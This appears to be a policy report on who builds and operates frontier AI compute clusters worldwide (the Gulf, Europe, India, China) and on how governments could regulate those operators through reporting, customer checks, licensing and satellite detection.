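Humain is targeting 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The three projects above total less than 300 MW, so Humain would need other sites or rented capacity to come close to its 2027 target. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, 1.7 GW would cost about $65 billion. Humain is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion through a domestic fund and wants to sign up customers before it builds, so that it can borrow against their contracts.

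### Europe's gigafactories

The European Commission wants to support large computing clusters, which it calls AI gigafactories. In June 2025 it received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. That December, the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals, which it later delayed again, while OpenAI's site at Abilene had an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips running. By June 2026, more than a year after the Commission announced the plan, construction had not begun on any gigafactory.

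The Commission had not settled who would operate the gigafactories. A European consortium could own one and still hire an American cloud company to run it. Such a site would add to Europe's computing capacity but would do less to build European experience or give European governments control over the operator.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the scheme will direct money to projects that move more slowly than commercial ones. They would prefer that governments speed up permits and grid connections rather than offer subsidies, because a data center that can get online will usually be profitable without public money.

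Interface, a European think tank, argues that Europe lacks demand for AI computing as well as supply. If that is right, faster permits won't be enough. In the Carnegie model, a fully running 100 MW site takes in nearly $200 million a month at first, so a gigafactory of that size would need customers who spend more than $2 billion a year. The model assumes that every country has such customers. This assumption matters because, in the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by 8.5%, more than twice the UAE's advantage over the United States.

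There is some evidence of demand in Europe. Developers are reportedly moving from Germany to Belgium because the German grid is congested, which they wouldn't do without customers. Mistral, a French AI company, invested billions in data centers in France and Sweden in early 2026. But Europeans can use a lot of AI without creating much demand for European clusters, because American companies can serve them from almost anywhere. Interface's argument is therefore strongest for clusters that European companies own and run, which are the ones that would give European states more control.

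France has the largest plans of the three big European countries in the comparison. Epoch AI lists a 1 GW campus for 2028, with Fluidstack as the builder, Mistral as the user and the UAE among the investors. Sesterce plans another 600 MW in eastern France by the same year. It mentioned 500,000 GPUs, but Epoch AI lowered its estimate to 300,000 because the higher number didn't fit the stated power. The French government has also prepared sites with land permits, as well as four sites near power stations that could get a grid connection almost immediately.

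Grid connections are slower in the UK, taking about three years in Scotland and five or more in some other places. Industrial electricity also costs about three times as much as in the United States. The UK has people with relevant experience. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it uses chips that Google owns and runs. The neocloud Nscale is British, but its planned frontier site is in Portugal, so Portugal will have to share power over the operator with the UK.

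### Japan and India

Japan's SoftBank is a partner in Stargate UAE and owns SB Energy, which is building OpenAI's campus in Texas. SoftBank has the money and contacts for a frontier cluster, but the largest projects it supports are abroad. Japan also has engineers who run scientific supercomputers. That work requires many of the same networking and cooling skills as running a frontier cluster, but not necessarily the ability to keep a single training run going on 100,000 AI chips.

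India's best-known plan is a 1 GW data center in Gujarat by Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate. Epoch AI expected it in 2027 and estimated its size at 1.1 million H100e, based on the planned power and a guess about the type of chip. If Reliance owns and runs the site, India will gain all four things at once.

Delays are the main reason for doubt about India. Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to starting up a 100 MW data center there, and power lines between Indian states typically take 30 to 36 months even without disputes over land. India has also offered foreign data center operators a 20-year tax holiday if they serve customers worldwide, which could bring more clusters there without giving Indian companies any ownership of them or experience with them.

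### Why governments own a smaller share

A state could also avoid depending on foreign operators by running its own supercomputer, as many governments did before the current AI boom. The public sector's share of the world's AI supercomputer capacity fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 20% by 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI estimates that the public sector's total capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 each year, which would make it about 34 times as large after six years. Private capacity grew faster, by a factor of 2.7 a year. Companies were building larger systems to train models and many more systems to serve their users, and income from those users helped pay for further systems.

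The largest machines in 2019 also had a different purpose. Summit, a machine with 27,648 Nvidia V100s at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was used mainly for scientific research. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had more than 50 times Summit's performance. Its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, and the cost of leading systems was nearly doubling every year. A research laboratory would find it hard to justify spending that much on one machine when it can't sell the results.

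Public supercomputers still train staff who answer to a government rather than a company, but even the United States would now depend mostly on private operators for a frontier training run. The Gulf states are trying state-owned or state-backed companies that also sell computing to private customers. Epoch AI puts these in a separate "public/private" category. If these companies reach their targets, governments could regain some ownership of large clusters without building more public laboratories.

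### Which states could manage alone

The table scores seven states against a threshold of 100,000 H100e in one place, as of November 2026. The scores are judgments based on the evidence above. A state marked "None known" may have sites that Epoch AI hasn't found.

| State | Clusters on its soil | Owned by its companies | People able to run one | Legal power over the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
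| United States | Yes, most of the world's | Yes | Yes, proven | Strong, including over American operators abroad |
| UAE | Almost, if Stargate UAE is on time | Unclear | Some, unproven at this scale | Shared with the United States |
| Saudi Arabia | None known, first large site under construction | No | Little evidence | Strong over Humain, weaker over tenants such as Nebius |
| France | None known, large plans for 2028 | No, but Mistral is investing | Some, unproven at this scale | Strong over Mistral, weaker over foreign operators |
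| United Kingdom | None known | Not yet, but Nscale has plans abroad | Some, many in foreign companies | Strong over Nscale, weaker over foreign operators |
| Japan | None known | No, but SoftBank finances sites abroad | Some, from scientific supercomputers | Strong over Japanese companies, but none runs a frontier cluster |
| India | None known, one large plan for 2027 | Not yet | Little evidence | Strong over Reliance if it runs its own site |

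Of these seven, only the United States could run a frontier cluster today without foreign operators. China, which has its own operators, is the only other plausible candidate.

Other countries could probably learn to build and run frontier clusters within a few years. xAI assembled 100,000 H100 equivalents in months with help from its suppliers, and a rich state could buy similar help. The UAE has the money, the electricity and nearly finished buildings, but it would have to recruit experienced engineers to a region under threat of attack. France may have a better base of skilled people, because Mistral trains its own models and is now building its own data centers, but France's large sites are further from completion.

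Replacing a foreign operator with a national one would not make any of these states independent of the United States, because they would still need chips that American companies design and whose export the US government can block. A national operator would give the host government more say over who uses the cluster and would keep it running if an American company withdrew, but it would not secure the next generation of chips. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, so a cluster without new chips would soon fall behind.

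## China's operators

China makes its own AI chips and has companies that run large clusters of them, but US export controls limit both the foreign chips it can buy and the quality of the chips it can make. China is therefore the clearest test of whether expertise or chips limits the number of operators. If chips are the main limit, Chinese companies should run their clusters competently but have little computing capacity.

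The evidence mostly suggests that chips are the main limit on China's operators. One Chinese company says it trained a large model on more than 50,000 domestic chips, which is plausible according to outside analysis. Yet none of the sites in China described below has a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. It is less clear how efficiently Chinese operators use domestic chips, because they publish few measurements.

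### The companies and their record

ByteDance has the best published record, thanks to the recovery system that kept a job on 9,600 GPUs productive 97% of the time.

Alibaba's engineers published the design of their training network, HPN, in 2024. It connects about 15,000 GPUs with two layers of switches, where a conventional design would need three. Each network card has two ports that lead to different switches, so a job can continue at lower speed if one switch fails. OpenAI and Microsoft described a similar idea two years later, with eight connections per card instead of two.

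Huawei designs the Ascend chips and also runs clusters of them. It reports training its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips with an MFU of about 30% (Cunningham, 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). That is respectable if most American developers find it difficult to exceed 40%, but it is Huawei's own figure. Huawei also says it has cut daily training failures by 70%, but it has not published the starting rate, so nobody can compare its current failure rate with Meta's.

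There is less evidence for Tencent. Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Huawei sent teams of engineers to Tencent, Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to adapt their training code to Ascend chips and keep the systems running. Even large, experienced companies needed Huawei's help with an unfamiliar chip, much as xAI needed Nvidia's help.

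The state telecom companies matter mainly as builders and owners. China Mobile has a center in Inner Mongolia for training AI models, according to China Daily, and Tom's Hardware reports that China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom all have sites next to Huawei's in the eastern city of Wuhu. These projects show that the companies can finance and build data centers, but not that they can keep a single training run going on thousands of chips.

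### Huawei's site at Horinger

The best-documented Chinese site is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that its three working buildings had about 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power in November 2026. The estimate took several steps:

1. Analysts looked for buildings with enough cooling equipment for AI chips, and left out the campus's northern zone, which had too little.
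2. They estimated power from the cooling towers, as at other sites. The result for four buildings, including one not yet in use, was 286 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the study.
3. They multiplied the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district. For the four buildings, this gives 217 MW.
4. They used signs of activity to date each building's start. A satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so spinning fans leave coloured streaks in the image.
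5. They inferred the chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs.

They checked the power estimate against the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW), which are about the right size for four buildings.

The third step is probably the weakest, because 76% is an average for a whole district. If Huawei's own buildings were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e and would already be a frontier cluster. If they aren't, the site should pass 100,000 H100e when its fourth building opens, which Epoch AI expects in late December.

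On 6 November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5%.

Another campus in Inner Mongolia, built by the data center company VNET, is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that it has had 123,000 H100e since December 2025. ByteDance may own and use the campus's Huawei chips, but Epoch AI marks this as speculative. The June table used for the earlier counts of frontier sites did not include this campus. The owner of its chips is almost certainly not one of the eight companies in those counts, so there are probably at least nine owners.

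A shortage of chips, rather than construction or electricity, seems to be holding these sites back. In September 2026, Huawei's chairman Eric Xu said the company couldn't make enough chips to meet demand in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. VNET opened its first building about 15 months after clearing the land, and Huawei took 20 months at Horinger, both within the normal range for American sites.

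Chinese AI developers are now planning sites far larger than Horinger. DeepSeek plans to build a 1 GW data center in Ulanqab and has advertised for staff to maintain its servers there, according to The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data center for domestic chips and switched on part of it, but the claim rests on a single unnamed source.

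It could take Z.ai a long time to fill that building. At the VNET site's power use per chip, 1 GW would supply about 725,000 Ascend 910Cs, almost half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

### What domestic chips demand of an operator

An Ascend 910C has about 76% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, and the newer Ascend 950 has only about half the H100's speed. Huawei used smaller pieces of silicon in the 950, probably because Chinese factories too often produce large ones with defects. A cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s takes about 40,000 of the Nvidia chips used at Abilene, 132,000 Ascend 910Cs or 200,000 Ascend 950s. If every chip failed at the same rate, the 910C cluster would have more than three times as many failures as the Nvidia one.

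Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them with a fast network. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 chips in 16 racks, while Nvidia's system joins 72 in one rack. Copper cables can't span that many racks at the speed the network needs, so Huawei uses 6,912 optical modules per system, or 18 per chip, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*.

A cluster of 132,000 chips would need about 2.4 million of these modules, not counting those Huawei would need to connect the systems to one another. If each module briefly dropped out once every 300,000 hours, the rate cited earlier for optical transceivers, the cluster would have a dropout every seven or eight minutes. The operator would need network software that reliably routes traffic around these dropouts.

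These systems also use much more power. Cunningham estimates that 42 of them would draw about 23 MW, or roughly 550 kW each, compared with 120 kW for Nvidia's 72-chip rack. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the Huawei system at nearly twice the Nvidia rack's speed, so it needs more than twice as much power for the same computing.

The table shows a similar difference between whole sites. The figures for Alibaba's H20 site at Zhangbei come from Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026).

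| Site | Main chip | IT power | Capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia GB200 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,240 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 H100e | 190 |

The last column partly reflects Epoch AI's assumptions about each chip. A Chinese operator can afford the extra electricity, but it has to build and cool a site more than twice as large to get the same computing power.

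Software has been another obstacle. Blablová and Rahman wrote in July 2025 that developers found CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, poorly documented and prone to crashes. Many teams therefore used Ascend chips to serve models and saved Nvidia chips for training. This has begun to change. Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, entirely on Ascend chips, but Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and another leading developer, Moonshot AI, still keep Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

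Cunningham's estimates also suggest roughly how much of the gap comes from the chips. On paper, Nvidia's GB300 is about five times as fast as an Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory. In large training runs, he estimates that the GB300 does eight to ten times as much work, with lost time and lower utilization accounting for the further factor of 1.6 to 2. Better operation and software could recover much of that further factor, but the fivefold difference in chip speed would remain. These numbers come from a model, and nobody has published a direct comparison of the two chips at this scale.

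### Meituan's run on 50,000 chips

The largest reported training run on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, best known for food delivery. In June 2026 it said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips.

LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion at a time, because it sends each piece of text to a few of its many experts. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives:

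6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about half of SemiAnalysis's estimate for GPT-4. If the model had used all its parameters for every token, training would have taken 33 times as much computation.

Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. This rules out the Ascend 910C and 950, which have more. Cunningham concludes that the chip was probably the Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB, or something similar. If so, 50,000 of them equal about 17,000 H100e, roughly the size of the cluster Meta used for Llama 3. But Meituan had to coordinate three times as many chips. If each server held eight chips and failed as often as Llama 3's servers did, such a run would stop about once an hour.

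Cunningham also checked whether the run could have finished in a reasonable time. At an MFU of 30%, the chips would need about 21 days without interruptions. He assumes they made progress for 40–75% of the elapsed time, so the run would have taken about four to seven weeks, with a central estimate of 33 days.

Meituan described several ways of coping with weak chips. It divided the work among them in six ways at once and arranged servers in groups of up to 48 with fast internal connections, which it says made training about 30% faster. It also says the model's error never rose so badly that it had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

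Cunningham finds this account feasible and consistent, but he can't verify it. Meituan has not published how long the run took, how well it used the chips, how often they failed or how much time it lost to recovery. Those figures would distinguish a skilled operator from one that just had a lot of chips. Outside tests rank LongCat below the leading models, but a model's ranking depends on its data and design as well as on the cluster.

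A larger training run would show more about a Chinese operator's skill. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could train a model the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilization and failures. Skill could therefore determine whether the run takes about one month or almost five. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish in about five days, so even the best operator in that range would need several times as long with Huawei's chips.

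### How much capacity China has

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Oracle owned about as much. Pilz and colleagues estimated that China hosted 15% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025.

The 15% comes from a sample of large systems that Pilz and colleagues could find, while Epoch AI's 5% covers the leading chips sold worldwide, including those whose location is unknown. The sample also had few of Google's TPUs, which made up about a fifth of the worldwide total by the end of 2025. If the sample had none, adding that share would lower China's 15% to 12%.

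Timing probably explains some of the remaining difference. World capacity tripled in 2025, while Nvidia's legal exports to China paused after the US tightened its rules, and China's share fell. Epoch AI's figure also leaves out smuggled chips, while the earlier figure would include any in the systems that Pilz and colleagues found.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total compute available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad, at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

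| Source of chips | Estimate (H100e) | In Epoch AI's 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | Yes |
| Huawei | 700,000 | Yes |
| Other Chinese chip makers | 200,000 | No |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | No |
| Rented abroad | 1,030,000 | No |

The first two rows add up to 5.8% of a world total of 20 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's share. ChinaTalk took most of those numbers from Epoch AI, so the match is not independent confirmation. All five rows add up to 14%. The similarity to the 15% for hosted supercomputers is a coincidence, because more than a third of ChinaTalk's total is outside China.

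A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the computing needs of Chinese AI models and got nearly the same figure. ChinaTalk still considers its figure accurate only to within a factor of ten. While preparing the first article, it raised its estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of one smuggling case.

Official Chinese totals for computing capacity are in exaflops (10¹⁸ operations per second) or petaflops (10¹⁵), but not always for the same kind of arithmetic. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a national total of 788 exaflops for 16-bit arithmetic in June 2025. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so this equals about 800,000 H100s. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a national target of 300 exaflops for 2025 in 32-bit arithmetic, which AI chips perform much more slowly. The two numbers can't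 be compared without knowing which chips they cover.

A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to an official speech that put China's computing capacity at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. That would equal 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China, but half as many if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic. The market research firm IDC had projected 1,037 exaflops for that date, so the two figures may not cover the same machines.

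Local totals are just as ambiguous. The district around Huawei's Horinger site has 62 computing centers with 143,000 petaflops of AI capacity, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. That equals about 145,000 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, or about 72,000 if it is for 8-bit. The 8-bit result is lower than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's site alone, so the 16-bit reading fits better, unless officials published the total before Huawei's newest building opened in August.

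Independent researchers have little to check these totals against. According to Epoch AI, American building and air-quality permits often give a site's power and owner, but these documents are less often online in other countries. Chinese substations are also often inside buildings, where satellites can't see the equipment. The sites at Ulanqab, Horinger and Zhangbei together have about 236,000 H100e, less than a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Most of the rest could be in smaller sites, or in large ones that nobody outside China has identified.

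### Chips rented abroad

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies could also rent American AI chips from foreign cloud companies, but US rules did not let them own the chips, as McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. He knew of no large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company both owned and operated.

Malaysia is the best-known location. Tom's Hardware reports that ByteDance plans to use about 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips there, in a $2.5 billion cluster that Aolani Cloud will own and operate. At the conversion rate for Abilene's chips, this is about 91,000 H100e, more than Huawei has at Horinger. Aolani previously had about $100 million of hardware, so it would have to learn to run a cluster about 25 times as expensive or get help from suppliers or ByteDance.

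Much larger clusters in Malaysia may also have Chinese users. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates 584,000 H100e at a site in the state of Johor but doesn't identify the chip owner. ChinaTalk says a cluster in Johor involving ByteDance and Oracle is the largest uncertainty in its estimate of rented capacity. The two could be the same site, but their both being in Johor is only weak evidence of that. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* also names Tencent among the Chinese companies in Johor.

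ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million rented H100e has a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate comes from a simulation that combines guesses about known projects with an allowance for undiscovered ones. The four big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

Distance probably doesn't prevent Chinese companies from using these chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts they can, because messages take too long to travel between China and the clusters, but the distance to the developer's office hardly matters during training as long as the chips are together. Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad are probably a greater obstacle, as one of ChinaTalk's readers argued.

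Smuggled chips are a better test of Chinese operators' skill, because Nvidia won't service them. The Decoder cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek was training on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips in late 2025. If so, its engineers had to keep them working without the help xAI and Imbue relied on. ChinaTalk says it is still unclear how well anyone can repair such a cluster without Nvidia.

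Rented capacity could soon grow much faster than China's own. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter limits on such rentals, expects rented capacity to rise from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Epoch AI expects all the Ascend chips that Huawei makes in 2026 to total 880,000 H100e.

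## Rules aimed at the companies that run the clusters

In November 2026 the United States began to require foreign data centers to check who is renting their American chips, and to get a licence before they rent more than a small amount to Chinese companies. Researchers had already proposed duties on operators for a broader purpose, which was to oversee the training of the most capable AI models. Their argument runs as follows:

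1. Training a frontier model takes a very large cluster.
2. Governments can find such clusters, measure them, and cut a user off from them.
3. Few companies run them.
4. Duties on those few companies would therefore cover most frontier training at little cost to anyone else.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) why chips are easier to control than the other inputs to a model. Large clusters are hard to hide because they need so much power and equipment. Inspectors can count the chips, and whoever holds them can shut a user out, if necessary by unplugging the network. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because people can easily copy them. Skilled people are hard to measure, and civil liberties limit what a government may do to them. So even if the need for expertise kept the number of operators small, a rule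 would still have to target the clusters rather than the experts.

### How large a cluster does a frontier model need?

Laws usually define a frontier model by how many operations its training took. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and a US executive order from 2023, since revoked, used 10²⁶. The time a cluster needs to reach such a threshold is:

time in seconds = operations ÷ (H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × utilization)

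At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100e would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days, and 15,000 H100e would do so in 97 days. A company can therefore train a model that legally counts as frontier using a cluster about a seventh the size of the frontier clusters counted in earlier sections. Meituan's reported run of about 10²⁵ operations probably used around 17,000 H100e.

The cluster needed for a given level of capability also shrinks over time. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 falls by a factor of about four each year, because of better algorithms and cheaper chips. After three years, the same capability would cost about a 64th as much. The largest site's capacity has more than tripled each year, so the leading developers have kept moving to bigger clusters. A rule on large operators can keep covering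 the newest models, but within a few years it will stop covering everyone who can train a model at a given level of capability. If the worry is that a model could help someone design a pathogen, for example, the rule delays wider access to that ability but doesn't prevent it.

Ord raises a different problem, which is that developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each task. He suggests a rough rule for comparing this with more training, counting in factors of ten:

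effective size = factors of ten in training + 0.7 × factors of ten in extra computing per task

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual computing per task would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform almost as well as a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, although its training computing would be well below both legal thresholds. The developer could also spread the extra work over many ordinary data centers, because separate tasks don't need a shared network.

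This approach has limits. Many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of computing, although Ord says developers are quickly finding better ones. Each answer would also take thousands of times as much computing, so using the model widely would still require many chips. Ord was writing when reports suggested that larger training runs were no longer bringing worthwhile gains. Companies have kept building larger sites since then, but they use them to serve models as well as to train them, so the construction doesn't show that the largest training runs still need such sites.

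Large clusters are still the fastest way to train the newest models, so I would keep a weaker version of the argument's first step.

Large clusters are no longer the only way to reach a given level of capability. Methods that let distant sites train a model together, such as DiLoCo, further weaken the link between capability and large clusters.

### Finding clusters from above

A government doesn't have to wait for operators to report their clusters. Epoch AI looks for three features in satellite images that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators, and a substation. It then estimates the power of the computers inside:

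IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The capacity estimate for each unit comes from a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google site in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure.

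Product specifications suggest that an estimate based on cooling equipment could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same sites. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. Analysts first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building that size.

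The method also misses some sites. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI also says it may be missing many sites below 100 MW. With the chips used at Abilene, 100,000 H100e needs about 81 MW, so a frontier cluster can now be small enough to miss. These gaps help explain why Epoch AI's database covers only about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity.

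Most of the companies in the database weren't trying to hide. Epoch AI often learns of a site from an announcement or a news report, then looks for it in images. A government that wanted to conceal a cluster wouldn't announce it and could put the cooling equipment where it is harder to spot. Even a perfect image can't show who is using the chips or what for.

### What an operator can see and do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) studies what a cloud company could do for a regulator. What a company can see depends on its role. At Abilene, Crusoe can see how much power the buildings use. Oracle, if it runs the chips, can also see how many of them OpenAI has and for how long, how busy they are, and how much data they exchange. Only OpenAI can see the code and the training data, because cloud companies normally design their systems so that they can't see customers'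 work.

Reporting large clusters and runs would be the easiest duty to meet. Cloud companies already record chips and hours to bill their customers, and customers would find these records very hard to falsify. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the time used gives the most computing a customer could have done. For 100,000 H100e over 30 days, that is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. This is enough to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, but the customer could instead have used the chips to train several smaller models or serve a chatbot.

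Operators could often tell these uses apart without reading any code. Large-scale training keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, produces regular patterns of traffic between them, and exchanges little data with the internet. In one test described by Heim and colleagues, software trained on more than 3,000 recorded jobs identified the type of AI model with 95% accuracy. But the jobs were more uniform than those of real customers, and a 5% error rate may still be too high. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 jobs, and the law covers 10 of them as training runs. Software that is wrong 5% of the time would flag about 9 or 10 of those runs and about 50 other jobs. The operator could avoid most of the false alarms by checking only the few customers with enough chips for a frontier run.

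Some of this software needs only a record of power use, which even a landlord has. But operators have started smoothing out the power swings of training to protect the grid, and this would probably also hide some of the pattern the software detects.

A customer could disguise its training to avoid attention, though this would probably slow the training down. It could also split the work among several cloud companies, much as money launderers break up large deposits, so a regulator would need to combine reports from all the large operators.

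Customer checks depend on facts that customers can fake, such as names, billing addresses and internet addresses. Heim and colleagues suggest checking customers as banks do, by investigating high-risk ones in depth and tracing who ultimately owns them. This is practical for a few customers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars. It is harder when a customer rents the chips out to others, because the operator may know nothing about the final user.

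Security standards could require operators to guard buildings, update firmware, and isolate customers' machines from one another. The better cloud companies already do these things, and Heim and colleagues think they stop most opportunistic attackers but not a foreign intelligence service. The developer is usually responsible for its own accounts and software, so a standard for operators alone would leave open some ways to steal a model.

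Licensing requires less technical judgment from the operator, which would withhold the chips until the developer showed that it had a licence or had notified the government of a planned run. The licensing authority would make the difficult decision about whether a model is safe enough.

Outside inspectors could count the chips and compare the operator's logs with what the developer declared. Heim and colleagues compare such checks to tax audits, which can deter cheating even if most people never face one. To learn which data went into a model or what the model can do, inspectors would need the developer's cooperation. Chips that can certify facts about a computation without revealing the code might eventually help, but they need more development.

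Stopping a run is technically simple, since an operator can close the customer's account or cut the power. But it can't stop one dangerous model and leave the customer's others running unless it can see what each job is. A developer with a copy of its latest checkpoint could also resume the run on another large cluster. Having few operators helps most here, because a stop order works only if every operator with enough chips obeys it.

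Many developers, however, operate their own clusters. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which mostly use chips owned by their own corporate group, accounted for about half of the computing capacity that the five largest developers used at the end of 2025. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to developers that operate their own clusters, but a company that reports on itself doesn't provide the independent check that makes cloud companies attractive to regulators.

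Even a separate operator may be reluctant to act against its customer. CoreWeave got most of its 2025 revenue from one customer, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. An operator that stopped such a customer's run could lose most of its income or damage its investment. Penalties and outside inspection would have to outweigh those risks.

### Whom the law binds

By December 2026, most of the laws on frontier AI placed duties on developers. The table compares five measures.

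| Measure | Whom it binds | When it applies | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal on customer checks (2024) | US cloud companies and their resellers | Foreign customers | Verify identity, report training of some large models | Not enacted |
| US remote access rule (2026) | Chip exporters and foreign data centers | More than about 758 H100e for companies from China and some other countries | Check customers, get a licence | In force |
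| EU AI Act | Developers | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Assess risks, report serious incidents, protect the model | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

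Lawmakers had a good reason to start with developers, who know what they are training and can change it. Some of the developers' duties also affect operators indirectly. The EU's AI Act makes developers responsible for protecting the physical infrastructure of their most capable models, so a developer that rents its chips has to get that protection from its cloud company by contract.

California nearly went further in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required operators of large clusters to check customers who rented enough computing to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. The governor vetoed it, and SB 53, passed a year later, left those duties out.

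The federal proposal would have applied to the American cloud companies that run most frontier clusters. The Department of Commerce (2024) based it partly on a law that gives the president emergency economic powers. Cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. According to Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations On AI Training And IaaS Providers* (2024), they would also have had to make their resellers comply. The proposal did not cover domestic customers, who include nearly all the leading developers.

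i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal covered an incoherent range of services, gave too little guidance on what an adequate check would be, and ignored how little some providers know about their customers. In AGORA, a database of AI laws, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still lists the measure as not enacted.

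The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has a much narrower purpose but is legally binding. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when advanced chips go to a foreign data center that will supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data center takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence too. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

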